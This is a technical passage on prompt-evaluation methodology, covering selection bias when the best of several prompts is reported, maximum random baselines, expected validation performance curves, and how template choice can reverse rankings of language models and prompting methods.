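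### Five prompts that differ

Real prompts aren't equally good. Suppose the true accuracies of five prompts vary around 85% with a standard deviation of 4 points, which is more than the 2 to 3 points implied by Sclar and colleagues' format changes and much less than Voronov and colleagues measured for whole templates. With 32 examples and independent errors, noise has a standard deviation of 6.3 points, so the measured scores have a standard deviation of √(4² + 6.3²), or 7.5 points. The winner can be expected to score 1.163 × 7.5 = 8.7 points above the average prompt.

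On average, only 29% of this lead, or 2.5 points, is real, because true differences between prompts account for 16 of the 55.8 units of variance. The truly best of the five prompts is 1.163 × 4 = 4.7 points above average. The researcher therefore reports about 93.7% for a prompt whose true score is 87.5%, when the set probably included one with a true score of 89.7%.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, state the general rule, which adapts older results from statistics and animal breeding. Let s be the standard deviation of the true accuracies and τ that of the noise specific to each prompt. Then

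$$\text{selection bias} = \kappa_k \sqrt{s^2 + \tau^2}\;\cdot\;\frac{\tau^2}{s^2 + \tau^2}$$

and the tuning advantage is the same product with s² in the last numerator. For five prompts with s = 4 this gives the following figures, each rounded separately:

| Validation examples | Correlation of errors | Apparent lead over the average prompt | Tuning advantage | Selection bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
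| 32 | 0 | 8.7 | 2.5 | 6.2 |
| 32 | 0.75 | 5.9 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| 872 | 0 | 4.9 | 4.5 | 0.4 |
| 872 | 0.75 | 4.7 | 4.6 | 0.1 |

A larger validation set reduces the selection bias but increases the tuning advantage, because the researcher picks a better prompt. With 872 validation examples, nearly all of the chosen prompt's lead is real and will also appear on a clean test set. But a comparison with a method that had one untuned prompt will favor the tuned method by about 4.5 points, and readers can't detect this from the test score.

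The selection bias is 6.2 points here, lower than the 7.3 points for equal prompts. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to their paper *The Optimizer's Curse*, found the same pattern in simulated business decisions, where the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options move further apart. This happens because an option that is clearly best needs little luck to be picked.

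### Measured inflation

Hu and Tang tested the rule on small Qwen models that rewrote their own instructions. In each round the model wrote four new versions, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current instruction on a small selection set. For the versions kept in the first round, which no earlier choice had affected, the gain on the selection set exceeded the gain on 600 held-out examples by 9.1 points with 16 selection examples, 3.2 with 64 and 0.1 with 256. The rule's predictions were 9.0, 3.8 and 1.3. These averages cover only 72 decisions, and the predictions were off by several points on some individual tasks, so the results support the size of the effect more than the exact formula.

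Reusing the same examples in every round increased the inflation. By the end of the runs, the score on the selection set was 13 to 20 points above held-out accuracy with 16 examples, and 1 to 5 points above with 256. Two published prompt optimisers, GEPA and MIPROv2, had a similar gap, with validation gains that were too large by up to 26 and 7 points respectively with 16 examples. Hu and Tang removed the average bias by scoring the starting and final instructions on 64 examples not used in the search, but any single estimate was still off by about 6 points, so a fresh test set also needs to be large.

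Selection bias also arises when someone rewrites a prompt by hand and keeps the new version only if it scores better. Hu and Tang work out the case of a rewrite that is truly worse by one standard deviation of the noise. Such a rewrite will score better about 16% of the time. If the standard deviation is 3 points, the rewrite will then look 1.6 points better on average while being 3 points worse. This happens fairly often in practice, since after the first round only 4 to 39% of the rewrites in their experiments were improvements.

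### The best of many guessers

The same arithmetic applies to the chance level. A model that guesses on a two-class task gets 50% on average, and researchers usually treat any score clearly above that as a sign of skill. But if they report the best of ten prompts, the fair comparison is the best of ten guessers. Yauney and Mimno call the expected score of that best guesser the *maximum random baseline*. With n examples and t prompts tried, it is

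$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{c=0}^{n} c\,\big[F(c)^t - F(c-1)^t\big]$$

where F(c) is the probability that a single guesser gets at most c examples right. The bracket is the probability that the best of the t guessers gets exactly c right. It equals the probability that all of them get c or fewer, minus the probability that all of them get fewer than c. The formula uses exact binomial probabilities, so it needs no bell curve. Ten guessers on 100 two-class examples reach 57.5% on average (the bell curve gives 57.7%). With 1,000 examples, it would take more than 10,000 guessers to reach that score.

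Yauney and Mimno applied the maximum random baseline to six models of about 7 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits per weight, on 16 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-bench Lite, a varied and often difficult benchmark. Each task had at most 200 examples. They tried up to 200 sets of demonstrations for each combination of model, task and number of demonstrations, and kept the best validation score. Of the 288 best scores, 255 were above ordinary chance, but 56 of those (22%) were below the maximum random baseline. Five tasks, including identifying languages and spotting formal fallacies, accounted for 51 of the 56.

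Published results with fewer prompts held up better. Mizrahi and colleagues reported the best of ten paraphrased instructions for each model and task. Of their scores above ordinary chance, 5 of 152 on BIG-bench Hard (3.3%) and 7 of 116 on BIG-bench Lite (6.0%) were below the stronger baseline. In Sclar and colleagues' search over 320 formats with LLaMA-2-70B, 5 of 51 such scores (9.8%) were below it, although each task had 1,000 examples. By the bell-curve formula, the best of 320 random guessers would score about 54.6% on 1,000 two-class examples, so only scores close to chance were likely to fall below the baseline.

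These percentages count only scores that might come from guessing, and selection inflates far more scores than that. A prompt that scores 92% but has a true accuracy of 85% is not counted, because its score is well above what guessing would be likely to produce. The baseline can also be too strict because it assumes independent guessers. When one model is tested with 200 prompts, the prompts share many errors, so luck can raise the best score less than it could with 200 independent guessers.

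Yauney and Mimno also set aside a quarter of each task's examples and tested whether the validation score could predict if the chosen prompt would beat chance on them. The chosen prompt beat chance 73% of the time. Comparing the validation score with ordinary chance gave the right prediction in 82% of cases, and comparing it with the stronger baseline did so in 79%. However, prompts that passed the stronger baseline were much less likely to fail on the held-out examples, so it suits researchers who want to avoid false alarms but is less useful as a general forecast.

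### The score as a function of the budget

For researchers who tried many options anyway, Dodge, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed reporting the whole curve instead of only the best score. The *expected validation performance* at budget n is the average best score that a researcher would get from n random tries. From B observed scores one can estimate it without further experiments:

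$$\hat E[V_n^*] = \sum_v v\,\big[\hat P(V \le v)^n - \hat P(V < v)^n\big]$$

where P̂(V ≤ v) is the share of observed scores at or below v, and the sum runs over the distinct scores. The structure is the same as in the guessers' formula, with the observed scores in place of the binomial distribution.

The five PET prompts for RTE score 61, 63, 63, 69 and 80%. If prompts are drawn at random with replacement, the expected best score for a budget of one is their mean, 67.2%. For a budget of two, the weights on 61, 63, 69 and 80 are 0.04, 0.32, 0.28 and 0.36, which gives 70.7%. For a budget of five, it is 75.9%. Two papers may therefore have used the same method even if one reports 80% after trying all five prompts and the other reports 67% after trying one.

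The estimate for five prompts is below 80% because the formula draws scores with replacement, so five draws can miss the best prompt. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that this makes the estimate too low on average for every budget above one. Their unbiased version averages the best score over all sets of n different tries. In the example, it gives 71.6% for two prompts instead of 70.7%. They also found that, at a budget of 20, 95% confidence intervals from the usual resampling method contained the true value only about 70% of the time. A 2021 follow-up, *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, compares the estimators by mean squared error (squared bias plus variance), because a slightly biased estimate that varies little can be closer to the truth.

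The formula fits hand-written prompts imperfectly because it assumes random, independent tries, whereas a person writes the third prompt after seeing how the first two did. The curve also uses validation scores, so it includes selection bias. With five equally good prompts scored on 32 examples, it would rise from 85% to around 92% even though no prompt is better than the others. On a large validation set, most of the rise is tuning advantage.

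Dodge and colleagues used the curves to show that the better model can depend on the search budget. They tried 50 random settings each of a simple classifier (logistic regression) and a convolutional neural network on film reviews with five grades. Logistic regression had the higher expected score for budgets of up to about ten tries, and the network was better beyond that. They also estimated how many tries it would take to match scores from earlier papers. On SciTail, an entailment dataset, a word-overlap baseline needed about 2 tries to match its published score, and the model proposed by the dataset's developers needed about 20. With larger budgets, every model scored well above the published figures.

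If two methods had unequal tuning budgets and the one with the smaller budget wins, more tuning for it would not reverse the result. If the one with the larger budget wins, the cause may be the method, the budget or both. Dodge and colleagues point out that giving both methods the same number of tries does not fully solve the problem, because years of experience with a popular model may have already narrowed its options to good ones.

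### Overfitting the selection score

The problem is older than language models. In *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, Cawley and Talbot (2010) used 13 standard datasets to study a classifier with two settings to tune. A common procedure was to choose the settings once, using all the data, and then estimate the error by cross-validation with those settings fixed. On all 13 datasets, this gave a lower error estimate than choosing the settings afresh inside each fold, by 0.02 to 1.19 points. The gap was often as large as the typical difference between competing classifiers.

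Cawley and Talbot also found that a wider search can make the final model worse. They compared the two-setting classifier with a flexible version that had a separate setting for each input feature. The flexible version can reproduce the simple one, so with perfect tuning it would do at least as well. On a heart-disease dataset, it had the better selection score but an error of 22.8%, against 16.7% for the simple version. In a simulation with 64 examples, the true error fell during the first 30 to 40 steps of tuning and then rose, while the selection score kept improving.

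This can't happen in the five-prompt model above, where adding prompts of the same average quality never lowers the winner's expected accuracy. It requires either a search that can adapt to the quirks of the examples or extra candidates that are worse than the first ones. An automatic optimiser that writes hundreds of long prompts comes closer to meeting these conditions than a person with five short templates.

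Cawley and Talbot's classifiers learned from the data, but selection bias can arise without any training. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026) explain in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* that it arises whenever researchers compare several options on the same labelled data and report the best score. They note that the same happens when social scientists choose between versions of a questionnaire.

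### When test answers guide the wording

Using the test labels to write a prompt is a stronger form of reuse than using them to rank finished prompts. For example, a researcher might read the wrong answers and add rules that fix them. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, ran a small diagnostic of this with GPT-5 as an automatic prompt writer. The task was to decide whether a piece of evidence counts as hearsay under American law. The starting prompt got 44 of 64 test examples right. After two rounds of rewriting with the test examples withheld, the new prompt got 47 right (73.4%). When GPT-5 received the test examples as feedback, the new prompt got 61 right (95.3%).

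Luck in picking a winner is very unlikely to explain a gap of 22 points. With 64 examples and a true accuracy of 73.4%, σ is 5.5 points, and by the bell-curve formula it would take well over 10,000 equally good prompts with independent errors for the best to reach 95.3%. More likely, the feedback let the optimiser write rules, or even answers, that fit those particular examples. The gap comes from a single run with an early version of the tool, so its size is uncertain, but its direction is not surprising.

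Using validation examples as feedback has a similar but milder effect. In Mitra and Mahmud's main experiments, the optimiser saw the training and validation examples but not the test examples. Over the 17 runs that produced a new prompt, accuracy rose by 7.9 points on validation data and 5.2 on test data, so about a third of the apparent gain did not carry over. In one run on the hearsay task, validation accuracy rose from 76% to 96%, but the test score improved by only one example out of 49. Eight of the 17 runs returned the last prompt instead of the one with the best validation score, so choosing the best-scoring prompt can't explain the whole gap.

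## Can the choice of prompt change which model or method ranks first?

A tuning advantage of 4 or 5 points hardly matters when one method leads by 30. Many published improvements are only two or three points, though, and at that size the prompts can decide which method looks better. Suppose that method A is g points more accurate than method B on average over all reasonable templates, and that both scores vary between templates with a standard deviation of s. With randomly drawn templates, the chance that B scores higher is roughly

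$$P(\text{B ahead}) \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{-g}{s\sqrt{2(1-r)}}\right)$$

where r is the correlation between the two methods' scores over templates. If A and B use unrelated templates, r is 0. If they share a template, r is higher, provided that templates which suit A also suit B. With a gap of 3 points and s = 4, B wins 30% of the time on unrelated templates and 14% of the time when r = 0.75.

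### Methods published on separate templates

Min and colleagues reported that channel scoring beat contextual calibration, which Zhao and colleagues had tested. Voronov and colleagues later found that the two papers had no templates in common. For film reviews, Min and colleagues used four short templates such as "A ___ one.", always with the label words *terrible* and *great*. Zhao and colleagues used more than a dozen templates, with label words such as *Negative* and *Positive* or *0* and *5*. The reported advantage of channel scoring could therefore come from the method, the templates or both.

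To separate these, Voronov and colleagues ran plain, channel and calibrated scoring on templates from a single pool. The ranges of scores overlapped heavily. For Falcon 40B on SST-2 with two demonstrations, plain scoring averaged 79% with a standard deviation of 17 points, channel scoring 81% with 9, and calibration 87% with 13. Calibration was 8 points better than plain scoring on average, but if each method got its own random template, plain scoring would still win about 35% of the time. (This is rough, since the scores don't follow a bell curve.)

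Which method came out best also depended on the dataset. The next table gives the share of settings in which each method had the highest average accuracy, where a setting is one model with either no demonstrations or two:

| Dataset | Plain (%) | Channel (%) | Calibrated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 37.5 | 32.5 | 30.0 |
| DBPedia | 5.0 | 12.5 | 82.5 |
| AG News | 32.5 | 10.0 | 57.5 |
| TREC | 25.0 | 15.0 | 60.0 |

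Calibration has a real advantage on DBPedia, which has 14 classes, but on SST-2 a researcher could report any of the three as the winner. Combining templates also changed the order. When Voronov and colleagues averaged the class probabilities over five templates, plain scoring with Llama 2 70B on SST-2 rose from 83% to 95% and calibrated scoring from 88% to 94%, so calibration went from 5 points ahead to 1 point behind.

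They also tested two ways of choosing demonstrations. Implicit topic models (ITM) selects the labelled examples that best predict a hidden "concept" learned for the task. Z-ICL needs no labelled data, because it retrieves unlabelled sentences similar to the test input and gives them random labels. With four demonstrations, plain scoring and ten random templates, neither method reliably beat labelled examples drawn at random. ITM had the highest average for every base model on AG News and for 80% of them on DBPedia, but random examples had the highest average for every model on TREC and for 75% on SST-2. Z-ICL never had the highest average, though the other methods had the advantage of correct labels.

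Voronov and colleagues suspect that part of the published gains came from a well-chosen template. Their reproduction, which used the original channel scoring, supports this for z-ICL with one model. GPT-J scored 86% on SST-2 with the original template and averaged 61% over ten random ones, although GPT-NeoX lost only 3 points. For ITM, the original template if anything understated performance. Random templates did better on average in eight of ten combinations of model and dataset, by up to 17 points.

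### Good templates rarely carry over

A shared template would make comparisons fair if the same templates worked well for every model and method. To test this, Voronov and colleagues scored 30 templates in each setting, took the ten best, and measured how much the lists from different settings overlapped. Their measure, *intersection over union*, divides the number of templates on both lists by the number on at least one. If two lists of ten share m templates, it equals m/(20 − m), so identical lists give 1 and lists with no templates in common give 0. Two lists of ten drawn at random from the 30 would share about 3.3 templates on average, which gives 0.2.

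Among 19 base models, only a few pairs on any dataset had an overlap above 0.5, which requires at least seven templates in common. Models from the same family did not agree much better, despite having similar architectures and training data. The ending from the film-review example, "It was ___", was the best for Llama 2 70B under plain scoring and one of the worst for Falcon 40B.

For a single model, changing the scoring method also changed which templates were best. Averaged over the 19 models, the overlap in best templates between pairs of methods ranged from 0.23 on TREC, barely above chance, to 0.54 on DBPedia. Adding demonstrations could also change which templates were best, even when the researchers chose the demonstrations by the same method.

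The measure is strict, because a template that falls from tenth to eleventh place drops off the list even though its accuracy may be almost the same. Rank correlations over all 30 templates were higher than the overlaps, probably because models differ less in which templates work badly than in which work best. This fits Perez, Kiela and Cho's experiments, in which templates transferred fairly well between models of similar size. A template tuned for one model is therefore usually tolerable for another, but it still puts the second model at a disadvantage that may exceed the difference under study.

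### Rerunning methods under one protocol

Zheng and colleagues reran several prompt-based fine-tuning methods with a common search procedure, based on the repeated random splits described in an earlier section. ADAPET is a variant of PET with a different training loss. FlipDA adds automatically altered copies of the training examples, and iPET retrains PET in several rounds on unlabelled texts that it has labelled itself. The table gives accuracies for ALBERT, with the earlier published figure beside the new one:

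| Method | RTE, published (%) | RTE, rerun (%) | WiC, published (%) | WiC, rerun (%) | COPA, published (%) | COPA, rerun (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PET | 69.8 | 72.8 | 52.4 | 53.9 | 95.0 | 81.8 |
| ADAPET | 76.5 | 74.3 | 54.4 | 58.1 | 89.0 | 81.8 |
| P-tuning | 76.5 | 63.3 | 56.3 | 55.5 | 87.0 | 85.3 |
| FlipDA | 70.7 | 70.9 | 54.1 | 57.2 | 89.2 | 87.5 |
| iPET | 74.0 | 72.4 | 52.2 | 54.8 | 95.0 | 84.0 |

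PET fell from a tie for first on COPA to a tie for last. ADAPET and P-tuning swapped places on both COPA and WiC, and on RTE their tie became an 11-point lead for ADAPET. All the COPA scores fell in the rerun, but four of the five WiC scores rose, and PET gained 3 points on RTE. The rerun scores have standard deviations of about 1 to 6 points over the four splits, so some of the smaller reversals may not appear in another rerun.

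The choice of prompt cannot explain most of this. P-tuning learns its prompt instead of using a manual one, yet it lost 13 points on RTE. PET also lost 13 points on COPA, where there were only two manual prompts, so a lucky choice is unlikely to explain the drop. The new protocol simultaneously changed the training examples, the search over training settings and the method for choosing when to stop training. Earlier teams had also differed on these points, with some fixing their settings in advance and others tuning them on a small validation set.

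Prompts affected test scores within the new protocol. Zheng and colleagues varied one factor at a time for PET on DeBERTa. On RTE, the standard deviation of the test score was 10 points across manual prompts, 1.9 across orders of the training examples, and about 1 or less across batch sizes, learning rates and evaluation frequencies. They concluded that every method in a comparison should get the same search over settings, including prompts.

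The choice of base model also affected the ranking. ADAPET beat PET by 3.7 points on ALBERT, averaged over seven tasks, but both scored 79.0 on DeBERTa. On both models, every prompt-based method beat ordinary fine-tuning by more than 15 points on average.

ADAPET had already lost its lead in an earlier test. Its published average on SuperGLUE was 77.3, ahead of iPET at 76.8 and PET at 74.1. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, by Perez, Kiela and Cho, chose ADAPET's settings using only 32 labelled examples and reported averages of 73.0 and 73.4, below both rivals. The prompt stayed fixed, and only two training settings varied. The best settings still reached 77.2 with that prompt, so ADAPET's earlier lead seems to have depended far more on tuned settings than on a tuned prompt.

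This result is weaker evidence against ADAPET than it looks. ADAPET trailed PET by about 1 point, but its average varied by 2 to 3 points between training sets. The PET and iPET figures also came from their own paper, which did not place the same restriction on how settings were chosen.

### One changed word and two models

The same doubts apply to rankings of models. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) tested 16 instruction-tuned models of 80 million to 15 billion parameters. GPT-3.5 paraphrased the instructions for ten simple word tasks from the LMentry benchmark and 15 harder tasks from BIG-bench Hard, and a human annotator removed the faulty paraphrases. That left about 240 paraphrases per LMentry task and 175 per BIG-bench task. The researchers tested each paraphrase on 100 examples, and ran only the 11 largest models on BIG-bench Hard. A further 14 tasks had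 7 to 12 human-written paraphrases each.

One LMentry task asks for a word without a given letter. These are the accuracies of two models from the same family:

| Instruction | Flan-T5-large (%) | Flan-T5-XL (%) |
|---|---|---|
| "Write a word that excludes the letter …" | 54 | 19 |
| "Write a word that lacks the letter …" | 12 | 81 |

The smaller model leads by 35 points with *excludes* and trails by 69 with *lacks*. The test probably had 26 items, one per letter of the alphabet, because all the scores are multiples of 1/26. Mizrahi and colleagues also picked this pair as a striking example, but chance is still very unlikely to explain such a large reversal. Across all the sentences where they replaced *excludes* with *lacks*, the smaller model lost 28 points on average and the larger one gained 46.

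To measure agreement across all the paraphrases of a task, they used *Kendall's W*. Each of m paraphrases ranks n models, and each model's ranks are added up. S is the sum of the squared distances between these totals and their average, and W compares S with the largest value it can have:

$$W = \frac{S}{S_{\max}}, \qquad S_{\max} = \frac{m^2\,n\,(n^2-1)}{12}$$

W is 1 when every paraphrase ranks the models in the same order. If the orders are unrelated, each model's high and low ranks balance out, so the models' rank sums are close together and W is near 0. With hundreds of paraphrases, W is almost equal to the average rank correlation between pairs of paraphrases.

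W ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 on the LMentry tasks, from 0.63 to 0.87 on BIG-bench Hard, and from 0.32 to 0.91 on the tasks with human-written paraphrases. So ranking the models with a single instruction is unreliable on some tasks, while on others it gives nearly the right order every time.

The rankings changed more in extreme cases. On one BIG-bench Hard task, T0pp (the 11-billion-parameter T0) ranked first under one paraphrase and ninth under another. Mizrahi and colleagues compared pairs of rankings by *Kendall's tau*, which, leaving ties aside, is the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite orders. In 15 of the 25 tasks with automatic paraphrases, at least one pair of paraphrases had a negative tau, so more model pairs changed order than kept it. But 175 paraphrases form more than 15,000 pairs, and the worst of them will agree poorly even if typical pairs agree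 well. Sampling noise adds to the disagreement, because the standard error on 100 examples can reach 5 points. On the film-recommendation task, W was only 0.63, yet the instructions had no statistically significant effect (p = 0.90). The models were probably too close in performance to rank reliably on 100 examples.

The order also depended on whether the ranking used each model's best paraphrase or its average over all paraphrases. On a rhyming task, Falcon-Instruct 7B and Vicuna 13B tied for first at 74% with their best paraphrases, but they averaged 17% and 15%. More generally, LLaMA-based models kept up with T5-based models at their best but fell behind on average, because many paraphrases brought their scores close to zero.

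### Choosing prompts to produce a winner

In *One prompt is not enough*, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) asked how much someone could change a ranking on purpose. They studied embedding models, which search engines and clustering tools use to turn texts into lists of numbers, with similar lists for texts that have similar meanings. Many of these models accept a short instruction along with the text, and their standard leaderboard, MTEB, scores each model with one instruction per task.

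The study covered six open models of at most 0.6 billion parameters and 11 English tasks, including retrieval, classification and clustering. Three language models wrote the instructions, which averaged about 8 words. About 40 instructions per task remained after near-duplicates were removed. The researchers combined the tasks by Borda count, which gives each model points for its rank on each task and adds them up.

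With default prompts, KaLM and Qwen3 took the top two places, e5-large came third and the three BGE models came last. When one model used its best prompt on every task and the others used their worst, any of the six could come first, even bge-small, which was last by default. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen present this as an upper bound, and such a leaderboard is unlikely to be published because each developer sets only their own model's prompts. In their milder, more realistic case, where one developer searched for the best prompts and the others kept the defaults, bge-large rose from fifth place to third and overtook e5-large.

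The search chose prompts by their benchmark scores, so the winning prompts' scores have some of the selection bias described in the previous section. Leaderboard scores have the same problem if contributors can check prompts against public test data. Most of the six models already had reported scores above the median across their own prompts, possibly because developers tuned the prompts deliberately or simply kept wording that worked. But the default prompts for the BGE models did unusually badly on several tasks, so using a single prompt can also understate a model's performance. The models are small, and larger ones may be less sensitive to the choice of prompt.

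### Optimising the prompt for each model

A more even-handed comparison optimises the prompt for each model separately. *Optimization before Evaluation* (Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues, 2026) did this automatically for five models on eight datasets, three public and five from the software company SAP. The paper does not name the models, which were all released in 2024. GPT-4o criticised each prompt and guided its revision. The rankings before and after optimisation had an average tau of 0.23. With five models, tau is only a rough guide for any one dataset, because its standard deviation is 0.41 around a mean of 0 when the rankings are unrelated. Still, an average of 0.23 over eight datasets is low.

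Their results on GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, show what can happen:

| Model | Shared prompt (%) | Optimised prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 83.3 | 82.0 |
| B | 85.0 | 89.7 |
| C | 80.7 | 85.7 |
| D | 81.3 | 93.0 |
| E | 81.3 | 88.7 |

Model D, an open model with only 8 billion parameters, moved from joint third to first. But the original ranking was close to a tie, because all five models scored within 4.3 points of each other and the standard error with 300 test questions is about 2 points.

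Part of the gain came from the scoring script, which took the last number in the output as the answer. For one problem, Model D correctly calculated that 91 trees were left but ended with "Tom has 91 trees left after 10 years", so the script recorded 10. The optimised prompt included an instruction to put the final answer prominently at the end, so the script found it. This helps anyone building an application around that script, but it doesn't mean the model became better at arithmetic.

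When Sadjoli and colleagues optimised the demonstrations as well, Model C's score on GSM8K fell from 92.7% to 82.3%, and it dropped from a shared first place to last. They ran each optimisation only once, and one unlucky search may be enough to cause such a fall. The optimised scores on the dataset for turning questions into database queries are probably too high, because all 56 of its examples served as the test set and the training and validation examples came from the same 56.

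### When rankings hold

Answer formats also explain much of the instability in other comparisons. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates each. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, switching the option labels from letters to numbers completely reversed the order of four open models when the researchers scored the probabilities of the options. They then let the models write their answers and had another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judge whether each matched the correct one. The table gives the average rank correlation between templates for the four open models:

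| Benchmark | Probabilities of the options | Written answers with a judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |

On MATH, the correlation was 0.96 both with the judge and with a script that simplified the answers and checked whether they were equivalent, so a good scoring rule doesn't have to involve a language model. Replacing Gemini with GPT-4o-mini as the judge barely changed the ARC-Challenge results, which is reassuring because Gemini was also one of the models under test.

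Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artefact of evaluation. The evidence supports this well for instruction-tuned models that write out answers to such questions, but the correlation of 0.50 on GPQA still leaves plenty of room for rankings to reverse. When human annotators checked one model's GPQA answers under all 12 templates, the model was consistently right or consistently wrong on only 52% of the questions. Individual answers can change even when average accuracy stays steady.

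The remaining reversals are consistent with the formula at the start of this section. On ARC-Challenge with the judge, Gemma 2 averaged 90.3% and Qwen2 85.9%, each with a standard deviation of about half a point across templates. Their 4.4-point gap is nearly six times the standard deviation of the difference, so no reasonable template would reverse their order. Llama 3.1 (82.6%) and Ministral (83.5%) were only 0.9 points apart, each with a standard deviation of about 1 point. If their variations were independent, they would swap places on roughly a quarter of templates.

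Rankings also hold when changing the prompt makes little difference to any model, or helps them all by a similar amount. Sadjoli and colleagues found little difference on a dataset of requests to a digital assistant, which the models had to sort into three types. Optimising the prompt changed no model's score by more than 2 points, while the two best models led the others by about 6, and tau was 0.95.

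Averaging over many tasks makes a reversal less likely if each task has its own template and the template effects are independent. With a true gap of 3 points and a standard deviation of 4 points between templates, the chance of a reversal falls from 30% on one task to about 5% for an average over ten tasks. The chance falls less if all the templates share a formatting choice that suits one model, such as a particular separator.

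Choosing the best prompt for each task raises the score on every task, so averaging over tasks does not remove the bias. If scores vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 4 points, the best of 40 prompts will score about 8.6 points above the average prompt, and the mean over 11 tasks will be too high by the same amount. This is why Kostiuk and Enevoldsen could move models up a leaderboard that already combined 11 tasks.

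## Do automatic prompt methods beat hand-written prompts or only weak ones?

An automatic prompt method generates, searches for or learns a prompt instead of having a person write it. The usual evidence for such a method is a higher score than some manual prompt, but this comparison can mislead in two opposite ways. If a researcher wrote the manual prompt once and never tuned it, the automatic method wins partly because it had more tries. If someone tuned the manual prompt on hundreds of labeled examples, it still looks like a sentence anyone could have written, and the automatic method seems needlessly complex.

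Suppose an automatic method writes prompts exactly as well as a person does. Both draw from the same pool, with true accuracies around 85% and a standard deviation of 4 points, as in the earlier example with five prompts. The formula for the tuning advantage then gives this ledger, in which a model run is one prediction on one example:

| Baseline | Side | Prompts tried | Labels used to choose | Model runs | True lead over an average prompt (points) |
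|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | Manual | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Untuned | Automatic | 100 | 32 | 3,200 | 5.4 |
| Tuned | Manual | 5 | 872 | 4,360 | 4.5 |
| Tuned | Automatic | 5 | 32 | 160 | 2.5 |

The automatic method beats the untuned hand-written baseline by more than 5 points but loses to the tuned one by 2. Neither result means that one side writes better prompts, and using a clean test set won't make that clear.

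### A hundred templates against one

Gao and colleagues compare their manual prompts with prompts found by a search that uses only the few-shot examples. One half of the search keeps the manual label words and looks for templates. It inserts the correct label word into each training review with a gap on either side ("A three-hour cinema master class. [gap] great [gap]"), and T5, a model trained to fill in missing stretches of text, fills the gaps. Because one template has to suit every example, the search adds up T5's log-probabilities for the same wording over the whole training set. It builds the wording token by token, keeping about 100 of the best partial templates at each step. The researchers then fine-tune RoBERTa-large once with each finished template and keep the one with the best validation score.

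The other half keeps the template and searches for label words. For each class, it lists the 100 words to which the model, before any fine-tuning, assigns the highest probability in the slot over that class's training examples. Two classes give 10,000 pairs. The search scores each pair on the 32 training examples, fine-tunes with the best 100 and picks the one that does best on the validation set. Thirty-two examples allow only 33 different scores, so many pairs tie at the first stage, which may be how some odd ones get through. For film reviews, the search found a sensible pair, *irresistible* and *pathetic*. For SNLI, one of the top three choices was *Hi* for entailment, *Watch* for neutral and *Worse* for contradiction.

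The main results use template search only. These are some of them, with standard deviations over five draws of the data:

| Dataset | Manual template | Automatic template | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.7 ± 0.9 | 92.3 ± 1.0 | −0.4 |
| MR (film reviews) | 87.0 ± 1.2 | 85.5 ± 2.8 | −1.5 |
| TREC | 84.8 ± 5.1 | 88.2 ± 2.0 | +3.4 |
| SNLI | 77.2 ± 3.7 | 77.1 ± 2.1 | −0.1 |
| MNLI | 68.3 ± 2.3 | 68.3 ± 2.5 | 0 |
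| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 64.5 ± 4.2 | 68.3 ± 7.4 | +3.8 |
| RTE | 69.1 ± 3.6 | 73.9 ± 2.2 | +4.8 |
| MRPC (F1) | 74.5 ± 5.3 | 76.2 ± 2.3 | +1.7 |

Across the 16 test sets, the automatic templates scored higher on nine, lower on five and the same on two. The average gain is 1.4 points, though this mixes accuracy with other measures. The largest accuracy gain, on RTE, is about 2.5 standard errors if the draws are independent, but one such result among 16 comparisons is weak evidence. That gain is also only 13 of RTE's 277 test examples.

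The gains on individual datasets are more informative than their average. The automatic search added nothing on SST-2 and SNLI, the two datasets on which Gao and colleagues had compared several manual prompts in their pilot study. It did better on TREC, QNLI and MRPC, which they describe as tasks where a strong manual template is less intuitive. So the search seems to match a careful person who has compared five or six versions, and to beat a person's first guess at a less intuitive task, though two datasets are weak evidence for the first conclusion.

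The comparison also favours the search in some respects. The search fine-tuned about 100 templates per draw against one manual prompt, although its training settings were fixed and those for the manual prompt were selected from nine combinations. The researchers chose template search over two other variants after comparing scores on four of the test sets. The search also depends on human work, because it starts from manual label words or a manual template.

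Ensembles allow a more even comparison because both sides can use the same number of prompts. On MNLI, with four prompts each, the manual prompts from PET scored 71.9% and the automatic ones 70.4%. On RTE, with five each, the manual prompts scored 69.2% and the automatic ones 73.0%. Ensembles of twenty automatic prompts scored 72.7% on MNLI and 73.1% on RTE. The standard deviations range from 1.5 to 4 points, so the four-prompt result on MNLI is close to a tie.

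PET's results in this comparison depend on Gao and colleagues having swapped the sentence order in its templates. In their pilot on SNLI, a single prompt scored 14.3 points lower with the original order. If they had kept that order, the automatic ensembles would probably have beaten PET on both datasets, by a margin that had little to do with automation.

### Prompts with no wording

After fine-tuning, even a good template may not be worth much. The table sets the null prompts of Logan and colleagues, which have no wording around the input, beside manual prompts. The scores are accuracies or, for CB, MRPC and QQP (duplicate questions), F1:

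| Dataset | RoBERTa, manual | RoBERTa, null | ALBERT, manual | ALBERT, null |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 63.9 | 59.9 | 73.5 | 53.7 |
| CB | 90.6 | 91.2 | 91.1 | 89.4 |
| MNLI | 66.5 | 61.6 | 65.0 | 58.2 |
| MRPC | 74.1 | 76.1 | 75.2 | 78.5 |
| QNLI | 57.4 | 65.8 | 73.9 | 67.3 |
| QQP | 62.9 | 65.9 | 59.9 | 62.0 |
| RTE | 68.8 | 54.6 | 61.4 | 59.2 |
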